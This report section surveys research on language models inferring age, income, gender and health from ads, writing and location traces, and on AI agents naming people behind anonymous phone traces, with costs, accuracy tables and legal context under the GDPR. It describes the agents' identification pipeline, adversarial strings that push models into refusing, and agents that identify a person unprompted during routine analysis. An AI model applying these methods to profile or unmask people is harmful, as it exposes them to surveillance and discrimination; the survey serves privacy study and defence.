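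A model can profile people without reading anything they wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used Facebook advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen and recorded with a browser plugin. Facebook's software chooses advertisements partly by predicting who will respond to them, so the advertisements a person sees partly reflect what the software has already inferred about them. Any browser extension with permission to read web pages could collect the same data.

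Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each of the 435,314 advertisements in words, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. Chen and colleagues compared the profiles with the volunteers' questionnaire answers. Their simplest baseline always gave the most common answer in national statistics.

| Attribute | Most common answer nationally | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
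|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 75% |
| Party preference | 3% | 40% |
| Education | 22% | 45% |
| Age, in seven brackets | 21% | 41% |
| Employment | 57% | 62% |
| Income, in twelve brackets | 9% | 9% |

The first two baselines are too low, because the volunteers were unlike the country as a whole. Always naming one gender was right for 36% of them, so always naming the other would have been right for 64%. The model beat that better guess by about 11 points, almost the same margin as in the ChatGPT study. Only 3% of the volunteers preferred the party that the baseline named. The other four options shared the remaining 97%, so always naming the most popular one would have been right for at least 24%, and possibly far more.

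The model failed to identify exact income brackets, although its wrong answers were somewhat closer to the truth than random guesses. A stronger model did no better on income. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified gender correctly 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the older GPT-4o and 74% for human readers, but it was right about income only 11% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. This suggests that the sessions contained few clues about income.

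### Refusals and rewriting

Companies can train their models to refuse to profile people, but in 2023 few did so effectively. Staab and colleagues found that models refused between 0% and 10.7% of their requests, depending on the company. Google's models refused most often, but many of those refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of models that process images and text, still found that refusal rates varied widely between models, languages and types of information. Someone who wants to profile people can choose a model that answers, as Zaman and Garimella did for about 63,000 predictions. Refusals also don't protect people when the company running the model wants the profiles itself.

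Another option is to change the text before an adversary sees it. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to replace names, places, dates, numbers and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Masking reduced accuracy most on the easiest facts, from 85% to 44%, and much less on the hardest, from 69% to 62%. The tool can recognise "Melbourne" as a place, but it would not remove "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city.

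Language models can anonymise text better than a commercial tool, because they can recognise the same clues as someone trying to infer personal facts. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model guess personal facts from a text and explain its reasoning, and another rewrite the parts that gave the facts away, for up to five rounds. On 426 Reddit profiles, this reduced GPT-4's accuracy at guessing personal facts from 86.7% to 41.6%, while the commercial tool reduced it to 66.3%. The rewritten text was also much easier to read. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the right city only 1.3% of the time but the right country 46% of the time, because removing every sign of a country is much harder than removing references to a street or a landmark.

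In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 Americans to rewrite short invented comments so that a model could no longer infer a particular fact. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. Participants most often paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Replacing a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as "MBA" with "my degree", worked better. Participants were also only slightly better than chance at spotting which facts a model could infer, and in real life nobody would have told them which fact to hide.

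*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* combines rewriting the text with inducing the model to refuse. The rewriting resembles the earlier method but also identifies the words that most influence the model's guess. A program then adds a short string of characters to the text, which it finds by trying up to 10,000 random changes and keeping those that make a model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. On small open models such as Llama 2, the combination cut the accuracy of the guesses from about 50% to under 5%.

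Those results depend on several favourable conditions:

- To find the string, the program must see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. The study therefore used only rewriting against commercial models. On real Reddit comments, this cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 73% to 33%.
- An adversary can remove the string. When GPT-4o cleaned the text first, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 0% to 34%, compared with 57% for undefended text. Simply cutting off the last few characters restored Llama 2's accuracy to 27%.
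- An adversary can guess when the model refuses. Counting random guesses, the success rate under the full defence was about 13% to 16%.
- Some models answer anyway. For one of these, the study used strings that steer the model to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. If this worked every time, an adversary who knew about it could just reverse the answer.

None of these methods guarantees protection against a better model or an adversary with additional information, such as an agent that searches for the writer's name. They also require the writer to control the text. People can edit a comment before posting it, but they can't always edit a message that an assistant sends for them, which is the situation *InferPriv* (2026) studies. They can hardly rewrite a log that their phone produces every five minutes.

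### Would this work on logs?

These results may not carry over to logs, which contain very few words. Much of what revealed personal facts in these studies was people's language, such as their use of Portuguese, fluent English or a regional word for groceries, and a list of coordinates contains no such clues. Writers also give reasons for what they do. The teacher might mention in a comment that she was taking her father to hospital, but her phone would record only the trip. Models have probably also seen far less data linking people's movements to their age or job than text in which people describe themselves.

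The advertisement study gives another reason for caution, because the model relied mainly on which advertisements people saw and much less on when they saw them. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order of each person's browsing sessions, accuracy fell from 75% to 70% for gender and from 41% to 38% for age, and hardly changed for the other attributes. Much of the information in a log is in its timing, so the diary would probably have to describe timing patterns explicitly.

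Place names supply much of the meaning that coordinates lack. A log entry such as "Northfield School, 08:01-12:40", repeated five times a week, is better evidence of someone's job than a single remark about marking prelims, which could be a joke or a quotation. People are unlikely to fake months of regular visits to a school.

Models can also infer personal facts without prose. In a smaller experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fields from the census records of 1,000 immigrants in New York. To guess income, for example, it used a person's area, marital status, occupation, citizenship and sex. It did clearly better than always giving the most common answer. For income, sex and place of birth, it nearly matched programs trained on about 100,000 similar records.

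The closest comparison comes from 212 of the Indian ChatGPT users, who also donated their Google and YouTube histories. Search queries are short and unexplained, but Llama 3.3 inferred about as much from them as from conversations. Google searches gave a higher weighted F1 than conversations for income (0.62 against 0.56), as did YouTube searches for religion (0.83 against 0.71). Conversations were better for age, education and voting preference. Lists of watched videos, which are the most like logs because they record behaviour without the user's own words, gave the lowest scores for five of the six attributes. They scored 0.86 for gender, but always answering "male" would have scored 0.74 because 174 of the 212 people were men.

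These results suggest that a model should do best on facts that are nearly explicit in a place name, such as the teacher's job, and worse on facts that depend on why someone visited a place, such as her health.

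## How well do language models infer age, income and other traits from location traces?

Few researchers have asked a language model to guess someone's traits from their movements alone. The most direct attempt is HiCoTraj, a method by Xie and colleagues that gives the model a written diary of a person's movements. The diary helps because models handle raw coordinates poorly. In *MobQA* (2025), a set of 5,800 questions and answers about real GPS traces, models could look up facts but did poorly at interpreting long traces.

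### From a diary to an income bracket

In HiCoTraj's format, part of the teacher's week might look like this:

```
Mon (Weekday) 08:01-16:10 (489 min)  Northfield School: Work, School, DropOff
Thu (Weekday) 17:32-18:05  (33 min)  Fairway Discount Foods: BuyGoods, Work
Sat (Weekend) 10:04-11:20  (76 min)  Harbour Library: Recreation, Work
Average activities on weekdays: 3.1, weekends: 2.0
```

The labels list everything people might do at a place, so the first line could describe a teacher, a pupil or a parent dropping off a child, and only the length of the stay makes the parent unlikely.

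The method has three stages. The model might first list five long weekday stays at one school and a weekly stop at a discount supermarket, then describe a fixed routine, cheap shopping and free leisure. In the third stage, it guesses income by rating five indicators from 1 to 10: the price level of the places visited, the wealth of the neighbourhoods, the cost of leisure, the kind of shops and the means of transport. It might rate the teacher 4, 5, 2, 3 and 6, and choose "middle" ($35,000 to $75,000) from six brackets that run from under $15,000 to over $200,000. This guess is reasonable, but thrifty people with high incomes also use libraries, and the diary doesn't record savings or a partner's salary.

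Xie and colleagues ran the method on 6,000 people with two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, without giving either model any labelled examples. The table gives F1 averaged over all classes, with each class weighted equally.

| Trait | Uniform guessing | Mistral-7B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Mistral-7B F1 | Qwen3-8B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 classes) | 25% | 44.2% | 36.6% | 0.318 | 0.330 |
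| Income (6 classes) | 17% | 29.3% | 28.5% | 0.133 | 0.143 |
| Education (5 classes) | 20% | 25.4% | 23.8% | 0.123 | 0.189 |

Both models beat uniform guessing on every trait. Xie and colleagues don't report class sizes, so it is unclear whether the models also beat always guessing the most common class. If 30% of the people were in the most common income bracket, a program that always guessed that bracket would have beaten both models on income.

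The F1 scores suggest that the models leaned on common answers. Random guessing would give an F1 of up to 0.17 for income, depending on how uneven the brackets are, and the models scored 0.13 and 0.14. For education, random guessing would give up to 0.20, and the models scored 0.12 and 0.19. The models may therefore have been no better than chance at telling people apart by income or education. Age is the only trait on which both models clearly beat random guessing by both measures.

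The three stages also contributed very little. When Xie and colleagues removed the first stage, Mistral's accuracy on income fell from 29.3% to 28.9%, and when they removed the second, it fell to 29.0%. These drops amount to 24 and 18 people out of 6,000.

Xie and colleagues' chart doesn't support their description of the language models' performance as competitive with a conventional program that they trained on labelled traces. The trained program's accuracy ranged from about 41% to 68%, depending on the trait and the amount of training data. Even its lowest accuracy was more than 11 points above the language models' best results on income and education, and its lowest F1, about 0.38, was higher than any F1 that the language models achieved. The program used only the time, length and weekday of each stay and the activity labels, not the names of the places. The language models' advantage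 is that they need no labelled traces, which are hard to get, so even their poor guesses may be useful to an adversary who has none.

### Simulated people

The 6,000 people in this test are simulated, although the abstract of HiCoTraj refers to real-world trajectory data. Their traces come from a simulation of Los Angeles that Stanford, He and colleagues (2024) built for *NUMOSIM* to test software that detects unusual movements. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded both projects.

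The simulation creates 200,000 people in two steps:

1. A neural network receives a person's traits and those of the rest of the household, and writes a schedule of activities such as "Work 09:00-17:00". It learned to do this from 180,000 samples in a 2017 US travel survey.
2. A second procedure assigns a real place to each activity. It chooses among places that suit the activity so that commuting times, daily distances and the number of places visited resemble published statistics.

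The simulation therefore links traits to movements only in the ways the neural network learned from the survey. As Stanford and colleagues describe it, the second step doesn't use income. If so, a rich simulated person is no more likely than a poor one to shop at an expensive store, and three or four of HiCoTraj's five income indicators depend on a pattern that the simulation never created. This would also explain why the trained program did so well without place names, since most of the information would be in the schedule.

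The simulation probably makes the task harder than real life in this respect. But it also makes the task easier by giving the correct place for every stay, whereas a real phone might record a visit to a clinic as a visit to the pharmacy below it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

The models were also small. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B have 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and can run on a good laptop. A much larger model might have done better, but no model can find a pattern of visits to expensive shops in data that doesn't contain one.

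### Trained programs and real people

Surveys in which real people recorded both their trips and their traits give better evidence of how much movements reveal. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) used three rounds of a household travel survey around Seattle, each with more than 5,000 people. They trained four kinds of machine-learning model to predict traits from features such as the share of trips to shops, the time of the first departure and the share of trips taken alone.

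The table compares the accuracy of the best program for each trait with that of always guessing the most common answer, which is calculated from the survey's published totals. In the first test, data from all three survey rounds were randomly split into training and test sets. In the second, the programs trained on the 2017 and 2019 rounds and predicted the traits of people surveyed in 2023.

| Trait | Most common answer, all rounds | Best program, all rounds | Most common answer, 2023 | Best program, 2023 |
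|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (6 bands) | 31% | 53% | 30% | 49% |
| Gender | 49% | 55% | 48% | 52% |
| Household income (5 bands) | 54% | 56% | 59% | 59% |
| Number of children at home | 69% | 81% | 67% | 76% |

On the 2023 round, the best program was 59% accurate at predicting income, no better than always guessing the top band, $100,000 or more. It could rank people by income to some extent, but not well enough to change the single best guess for most of them. The slight gain in the first test may come partly from families, since a random split can put one spouse in the training data and the other in the test data, and the two share the same income and many of the same trips.

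Gender was nearly as hard to infer. No feature had a correlation with gender above 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Men cycled more and travelled alone more often, and women made more shopping trips and errands, but the differences were small. Age and whether a household had children were easier to infer, largely because of school trips. People who made a larger share of their trips for school tended to be younger (a correlation of about −0.50), and roughly one person in seven in the survey was under 18. Households with children also made many trips to escort someone.

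These people recorded the purpose of each trip, how they travelled and who went with them. A phone log contains none of this directly, so a program would have to infer it first and would make mistakes. But the programs didn't use place names, which a language model could interpret, so the results aren't an upper limit on what a language model could infer from a detailed trace.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model on real trips from the 2017 round of the same survey. In *Where You Go is Who You Are*, the model estimates how much a person values each activity at each hour, and a program simulates days from these values. The values are adjusted until the simulated days resemble the real ones. From these values, the model infers the person's attitudes, the social pressures they face and how much control they have over travel. It then guesses traits from these inferences and from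 facts about the home area, such as population density. The paper reports a 30.93% improvement in gender prediction over earlier methods. If that is a relative gain on a baseline of about 50%, accuracy would be around 65%, well above what Uğurel and colleagues achieved. That would be a surprisingly large gain for such a weak signal, and it needs replication.

### Working out what kind of place it was

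With real traces, someone has to work out what each place is, a step that isn't needed with NUMOSIM. Wiedemann, Kounadi and colleagues (2023) tested this step in *Where you go is who you are*, a different paper with almost the same title, using visits that people in New York and Tokyo had shared on the social network Foursquare. A trained program used coordinates, times and a public map of businesses to sort the places into 12 categories, such as dining, retail and nightlife.

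When Wiedemann and colleagues moved each New York position by up to 200 metres, the program still put 49% of places in the right category. Without any coordinates, it was right 30% of the time in New York and 39% in Tokyo, based on when and how often someone visited. Bars and coffee shops have different hours, so visit times alone can reveal some of the information that people might hope to hide by blurring their locations. Accuracy was lower in dense areas. With positions off by up to 100 metres, correctly categorized places had an average of 58 businesses within 200 metres, compared with 85 for wrongly categorized ones.

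An adversary can get a fairly good picture of someone's habits without knowing what any particular place was. Suppose a program gives each of four evening stops a 60% chance of being a restaurant and a 40% chance of being a bar. Counting only the most likely category gives no bar visits. Adding up the probabilities gives 1.6, which is probably closer to the truth. Wiedemann and colleagues found that the second method gave more accurate profiles, especially when the coordinates were poor. A language model loses this information if it writes one confident label per stop into a diary.

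The figures are probably too high for ordinary life. The data covered only public venues that people chose to share, and left out homes and workplaces. A friend's flat has no listing on the map, so a program would have to recognise that the person was not visiting any of the nearby businesses.

### What the strongest models have and haven't shown

There appears to be no published test in which researchers had a 2026 frontier model guess real people's traits from their location traces and then checked the answers. Two studies from September 2026 come close.

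Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, obtained a week of phone locations for 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, along with their age, gender, occupation and income. They used trained programs, not language models, to infer these traits from 18 measurements of each trace, such as its spatial range and regularity. The study reports AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

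- Income above the median: 0.708
- Male: 0.559
- Aged 40 or over: 0.555
- White-collar job: 0.545

If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, 0.708 corresponds to about 65% accuracy on two groups of equal size, and 0.559 to about 54%. The gender figure is almost the same as in Seattle. The income result was much better than in Seattle, but the task was easier, with two equal groups instead of five uneven bands. Wang and colleagues also describe the labels as derived by the operator, which may mean the data company estimated people's incomes. If it based those estimates partly on their movements, the test compares one estimate with another. The occupation result may be low because the study left out couriers and taxi drivers, whose jobs should be the easiest to recognise.

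The study tested language models on predicting where people would go, rather than on inferring their traits. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received the recent movements of 1,000 residents and ranked 100 places by how likely each person was to go there next. With six days of history, its first choice was right 18.5% of the time. Adding the person's true age, gender, occupation and income raised this to 19.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 didn't clearly benefit either. The traits still changed GPT-5.5's first choice in 28% of cases, and on a subset of 800 people, replacing the true traits with someone else's cut its accuracy from 20.4% to 15.0%.

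Guessing a place from a trait and guessing a trait from a place both rely on knowing how much more often people with the trait go there than other people do. GPT-5.5 evidently associates traits with places and uses those associations, but they didn't help it predict where real people went. This is indirect evidence about inferring traits, though. The task concerned a single trip, whereas someone inferring a trait can combine clues from a whole week. The test was also awkward, since the true destination was usually the farthest place on the list.

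In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of each neighbourhood's residents and streets and asked whether the residents scored low, medium or high on measures such as distance travelled. The correct answers came from 976,652 phones in 8,756 neighbourhoods of Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. The three classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best language model for each measure averaged 43.5% accuracy, and the best trained program averaged 58.0%.

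The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 was the best language model in 20 of the 32 combinations of city and measure, ahead of much larger commercial models, so size alone may not fix HiCoTraj's results. The models' explanations also showed that they applied much the same rules to every city and measure, for example assuming that a given feature of an area always increases travel or always reduces it, although real relationships varied more. The models also treated protected groups unevenly, so their mistakes may affect some people more than others.

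### A neighbourhood's average and one resident

Abrar and colleagues tested models' knowledge of areas, which can be mistaken for knowledge of individuals. Suppose a city has two districts of 1,000 people each, and 700 people in Northside and 200 in Southside have high incomes. Someone who knows nothing about the residents should guess "not high" for everyone, which is right for 1,100 of the 2,000 people, or 55%. Someone who knows only which district each person sleeps in should guess "high" for Northside and "not high" for Southside, which is right for 700 plus 800 people, or 75%.

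Now suppose that a language model reads everyone's complete traces and is right 78% of the time. That is 23 points better than the first baseline but only three points better than the second, which uses only the home district. The model has learned very little about how a rich resident of Northside differs from a poor one. It would still label most of the 300 Northside residents without high incomes as rich, and most of the Southside residents with high incomes as poor.

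A fair test of whether a model can infer traits from a person's habits would therefore compare it with a baseline that uses only the home district, or compare only people who live in the same district. HiCoTraj's test did neither. The 18 measurements for the Shenzhen residents describe how people move, not where they live, so Wang and colleagues probably measured something beyond neighbourhood averages, if the income labels are sound.

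Averages are still useful to an adversary, because they can show how groups behave when nobody has labelled any individual. Suppose that 80% of the adults in one area and 20% in another are over 60, and that adults make an average of 2.9 and 1.1 garden-centre visits a year respectively. If people of the same age behave the same way in both areas, then:

0.8 × older + 0.2 × younger = 2.9

0.2 × older + 0.8 × younger = 1.1

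The solution is 3.5 visits for older adults and 0.5 for younger ones. *Learning Demographic-Conditioned Mobility Trajectories with Aggregate Supervision* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea to generate realistic traces for each group. Its method performed nearly as well as a model trained on individually labelled traces. The method needs areas with different mixtures of people. If older adults made up 50% of both areas, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and no amount of data would separate the groups.

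Someone could use group averages to guess the age of a person who visits garden centres, but the guess would still only describe people like her.

### Telling visits and faint habits

A single kind of place reveals more about some traits than others. Many habits each give only a weak clue to gender. Suppose that women make a certain kind of trip 10% more often than men. If the odds that a trace belongs to a woman start out even, one such trip raises them to 1.1 to 1, or 52%. Eight independent clues of the same strength would raise them to about 2.1 to 1, or 68%. But fifty trips to the same supermarket are not independent and count as closer to one clue than to fifty, so the evidence grows less than proportionally with the length of the trace.

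Religion and illness can depend on one building. In an invented city, 2% of people belong to a small church. Over two months, 80% of the members go there at least once, and so do 5% of everyone else, for weddings, concerts or voting. The chance that a visitor is a member is:

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 25%

That is more than twelve times the starting figure, though most visitors still aren't members. If 60% of members but only 0.5% of others go on at least six of eight Sundays, the chance that someone with that pattern is a member rises to 71%. The others with that pattern might include the organist, the cleaner and people who take an elderly parent. A model can interpret regular Sunday visits without any training on labelled traces, so its general knowledge should help most here. The teacher's visits to the cancer clinic are the same kind of evidence, but they suggest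 that the wrong member of her family is the patient.

None of the tests described here scored guesses about religion or health, although visits to places of worship and clinics were central to the US government's cases against data brokers. The best measured results are for age and children, and the tests on real people found only weak signals of gender. For the most sensitive traits, any accuracy estimate has to start from how reliably a program can identify the building and what share of its regular visitors have the trait. Both vary between buildings, so a visit to a cancer clinic with its own car park reveals much more than a visit to one above a pharmacy.

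## Can an AI agent put a name to an anonymous location trace?

An insurer can do little with a guess that the owner of 7f3a has cancer until it knows who she is. In June 2026, Thees and colleagues published the most direct test so far of whether AI agents can identify someone from an anonymous location trace. The adversary in their study has bought one phone's coordinates and times, but not its owner's name, and can use only what anyone can read on the public web. It may not use fake profiles or other deception.

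### How the agents work

The process has seven stages, and a coordinating agent checks the output of each before it starts the next. In outline, the agents do four things:

1. They find the home and work anchors from the hours that the phone spends at each place.
2. They turn the home anchor into an address and use a Swiss federal register of buildings to judge whether the address points to one household. A single-family house allows them to name a person. A small block of flats normally limits them to a partial answer, and a large one can end the search.
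3. They look in public sources for people who fit both the home and the workplace, rank them, and seek independent evidence about the best candidate.
4. They answer with a named person, a household whose members they can't tell apart, or nothing.

Later stages can add to what earlier stages found but can't change it. Without this rule, an agent with a promising candidate could move its estimate of the home's location to that person's address and then treat the match as evidence. But the rule also means that later stages can't correct a wrong house number.

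### The volunteers

Thees and colleagues tested the agents on simulated traces, because using traces from a broker would have meant identifying people who never agreed to it. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who consented to the use of their home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone positions around those addresses. They added gaps, position errors, some out-of-order records and short leisure stops at invented places, and examined a real broker's file to make the gaps and errors realistic, but identified nobody in it. They refined the agents on six other traces and made no changes after the final test began.

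Of the 43 volunteers, 21 lived in buildings with one household. A public residential register listed 19 of them, company websites named 33, and 32 had LinkedIn profiles. The researchers didn't select people for their visibility online, but people academics can easily recruit are probably more visible than the general population.

The researchers also searched the web themselves to judge how identifiable each volunteer was. They concluded that public sources were enough to name 25 people and find the household of two more, but not to identify the other 16.

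### Who the agents named and who escaped

The table compares the researchers' judgement with the agents' answers.

| What public sources allowed | Agents named a person | Agents gave a household | Agents gave no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | 18 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| A household | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |

The agents correctly named 18 of the 25 identifiable people (72%), which is 41.9% of all 43 volunteers. One of the 19 names they gave was wrong. The uncertainty is large because the sample is small. The 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, are about 52% to 86% for the identifiable people, 28% to 57% for all volunteers, and 75% to 99% for the share of names that were right. These intervals account only for sample size, so they would be too narrow if the volunteers were unlike the people in a broker's file.

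The agents did not name seven of the 25 identifiable people. For two of the seven, they found the correct household and therefore at least the right surname. For another two, they found the right name but judged the evidence too weak, because they couldn't confirm a workplace or because the home address seemed to be in a building with several homes. An adversary who accepted weaker evidence would have named 20 of the 25, but would probably also have misidentified more people.

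The agents failed to identify 16 people, in most cases because they could find no good public link between the person and their address. They stopped without an answer for 14 of the 16. For another, they matched a name to the wrong address and so named the wrong person. For the last, they inferred the wrong house number and reported the wrong household. People in the public residential register were easier to name than people with little presence online.

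The teacher would probably be easy to name if she lived in a detached house, appeared in a directory and had her photograph on the school's website. A colleague with an equally distinctive trace might stay anonymous if they rented an unlisted flat in a large block.

An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes of unattended computing. All 43 attempts cost about $96, or $5.35 for each correct name, and finished within a day with four running at once. If someone bought a broker's file and picked out the 500 phones that had visited a cancer clinic, trying to name all their owners would cost about $1,120. At the rates in this study, the agents would name about 220 people, 12 of them wrongly. At the bottom of the interval for the share of names that are correct, 55 would be wrong. Running the agents on a file of 12 million phones would cost about $27 million, so an adversary would more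 likely choose a group of interest first.

### What the test leaves uncertain

Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with the roughly 5% of drivers whom Krumm named in 2007. Their 41.9% figure is a fairer comparison, because Krumm's figure covers everyone he tested. It is still about eight times as high as Krumm's, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the agents.

The residential register listed 19 volunteers, and the agents named 18. The 18 were not necessarily all among the 19, but a simple program that looked up each home address might have found many of the volunteers. It would have had more trouble choosing between two people at one address or recognising a bad match. Thees and colleagues didn't test such a program, so we can't tell from their results how much better reasoning contributed and how much better directories did. Their claim that agents save labour is plausible,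 but they didn't time a human investigator on the same traces, so they didn't measure how much.

The agents ran only once on each trace. Language models often give different answers to the same request, so a second attempt might identify someone the first one missed. An adversary could also run several attempts and keep a name only if the attempts agree on it, which would probably remove some errors.

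The test covered only Switzerland, and the second step depends on the Swiss building register. Many other countries have similar registers, but in those that don't, the agents would need a less precise way to tell a house from a block of flats. Directory websites also try to block automated visitors, which may hinder a search for 43,000 people much more than one for 43.

The results also depend on the safety filters of the model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A different version might refuse the task. But Thees and colleagues expect that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could carry out much of the process on ordinary hardware. The provider would then have no record of the requests and could not refuse them.

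Real traces could be easier or harder to name than simulated ones. An adversary could compare real leisure stops with membership records or event listings, while the simulation's invented stops could only mislead the agents. But real positions may be noisier, which would make the exact house harder to find. The simulation also gave every volunteer a clear home, and many a clear workplace, whereas real traces include those of night workers, people who have just moved, and phones that report only when a particular app is open. Nobody has yet run a consent-based test on real traces to find out which effect is larger.

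### Agents that name people from text

There is more evidence on identifying people from their writing than from location traces. Text describes jobs, projects and interests directly, but it usually lacks the most useful clue in a trace, the exact location of the person's home.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. An agent with web search then named 226 of the users (67%). Of the names it gave, 90% were right, and each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, since they had chosen to publish who they were.

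Results can depend heavily on which people are tested. *AgentDoxx* tested models on 822 artificial interviews built from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified the person in 47% to 48% of them. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published about how professionals use AI, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because nobody outside Anthropic knows the true identities in the real interviews and the researchers used different models. Still, the gap is a reason not to apply the 41.9% from Switzerland to everyone in a broker's file.

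Scientists were easier to identify from those interviews because they described their published research. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific publications, each for under $0.50 and in about four minutes. A publication with several authors only narrows the search, but a thesis identifies the interviewee because it has one author. Lermen and colleagues believe they correctly named nine of 33 scientists, and their agent gave two other names that didn't fit.

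Having many more candidates made matching only somewhat harder. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. With 1,000 candidate accounts, the method found 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of its answers correct. With 89,000, it found 55%. Similarly, in country-scale location data, the share of unique traces falls slowly as the number of people grows.

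*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* includes a test closer to a location trace. An agent received two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in both. In one version, the shared clues were times and places, such as when someone started work and when they entered a restricted area. When the user asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 found the person in 90% of 20 cases and Claude 4.5 in 85%. When the user asked only for a routine analysis that needed both tables, GPT-5 still identified the person in 25% of cases and Claude in 70%. An agent that a company uses to study foot traffic might therefore identify a visitor without being asked to. However, the tables were far smaller than the datasets brokers sell, and every pair contained a match.

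The same paper repeated a famous attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings. The adversary knew roughly how and when someone had rated two films and had to find that person among 1,000 records. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, compared with 56% to 60% for the original algorithm, which specialists had designed for the task. When the adversary knew about eight films, every method was right at least 97% of the time. The agents' main advantage here was that they needed only instructions in ordinary language.

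Agents also named people from messier records, identifying ten people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006 but only one from 30 ChatGPT conversations. The researchers had picked the search histories for their repeated mentions of places, jobs and interests, so ten out of 40 is not a typical rate.

Telling a model to respect privacy helps, but not reliably. In the test with two tables, such an instruction cut identification of a named target to 3% or less for GPT-5 and Claude, but it also lowered Claude's score for completing the task from 0.99 to 0.45. In *AgentDoxx*, a privacy instruction cut the average success rate from 75% to 22% on interviews that at least one model had previously solved. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already retrieved the name, so anyone who could read its search results would see it too. Two of the five best configurations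 used open-weight models, whose users can leave the instruction out.

Newer models may also do better. Without the instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named 42% of the people in the same set of interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) named 95%. Similar progress on location traces might let agents identify people in the cases where the Swiss agents had the right name but hesitated. It would help an adversary less when no public source connects a person with an address.

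Once an adversary has a name, building a profile is cheap. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with the names and employers of 30 consenting academics, so it didn't test identification. Its agent, using GPT-4o, collected about 70 facts per person in five minutes for under $3, and 92% were right. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts, all correct. Academics leave unusually detailed public records, so this is close to a worst case, but a buyer who had named the teacher could add whatever her school, clubs and relatives had published about her.

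### When is identification "reasonably likely"?

In the EU, the cost of identifying someone from data helps determine whether data protection law applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that precede the regulation's articles, the distinction depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. A summary on the legal site Mondaq lists the relevant factors as cost, time, available technology and technological developments.

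Data may be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The leading case began when the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, sent the auditing firm Deloitte comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors under pseudonyms. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The Board still had a duty to inform the commenters, whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because the Board knew who they were when it collected the comments. The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in much the same way as the GDPR.

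A company that buys 7f3a's trace might cite this ruling to argue that the trace is anonymous in its hands, because only the app has the account holder's name. This argument is much weaker if the company can find her name with a few dollars' worth of computing.

In February 2026, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied a strict version of the test to databases of medical visits and pharmacy purchases that used codes instead of names (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*). The court held that such data are anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant, for example because identifying someone would take excessive time, money and labour. It upheld the privacy regulator's finding that the data were personal. The regulator had used a standard spreadsheet program to reconstruct the care people had received, and warned that outside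 information, notably geolocation data, could increase the risk of identification. The court considered it irrelevant that nobody had been identified.

By that standard, $2.24 and 17 minutes of unattended work are hardly excessive. The lower cost matters most for ordinary people. An investigator might always have spent a day tracing a politician, but few adversaries would have paid for a day's work to learn where a teacher shops. Agents make it reasonable to trace the teacher as well as the politician.

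In the Swiss results, 16 of the 43 volunteers weren't identifiable from public sources, but a broker can't easily tell in advance which of its traces belong to such people. If a substantial share of a file is identifiable, calling the file anonymous is hard to defend, although the rulings above don't set a maximum percentage.

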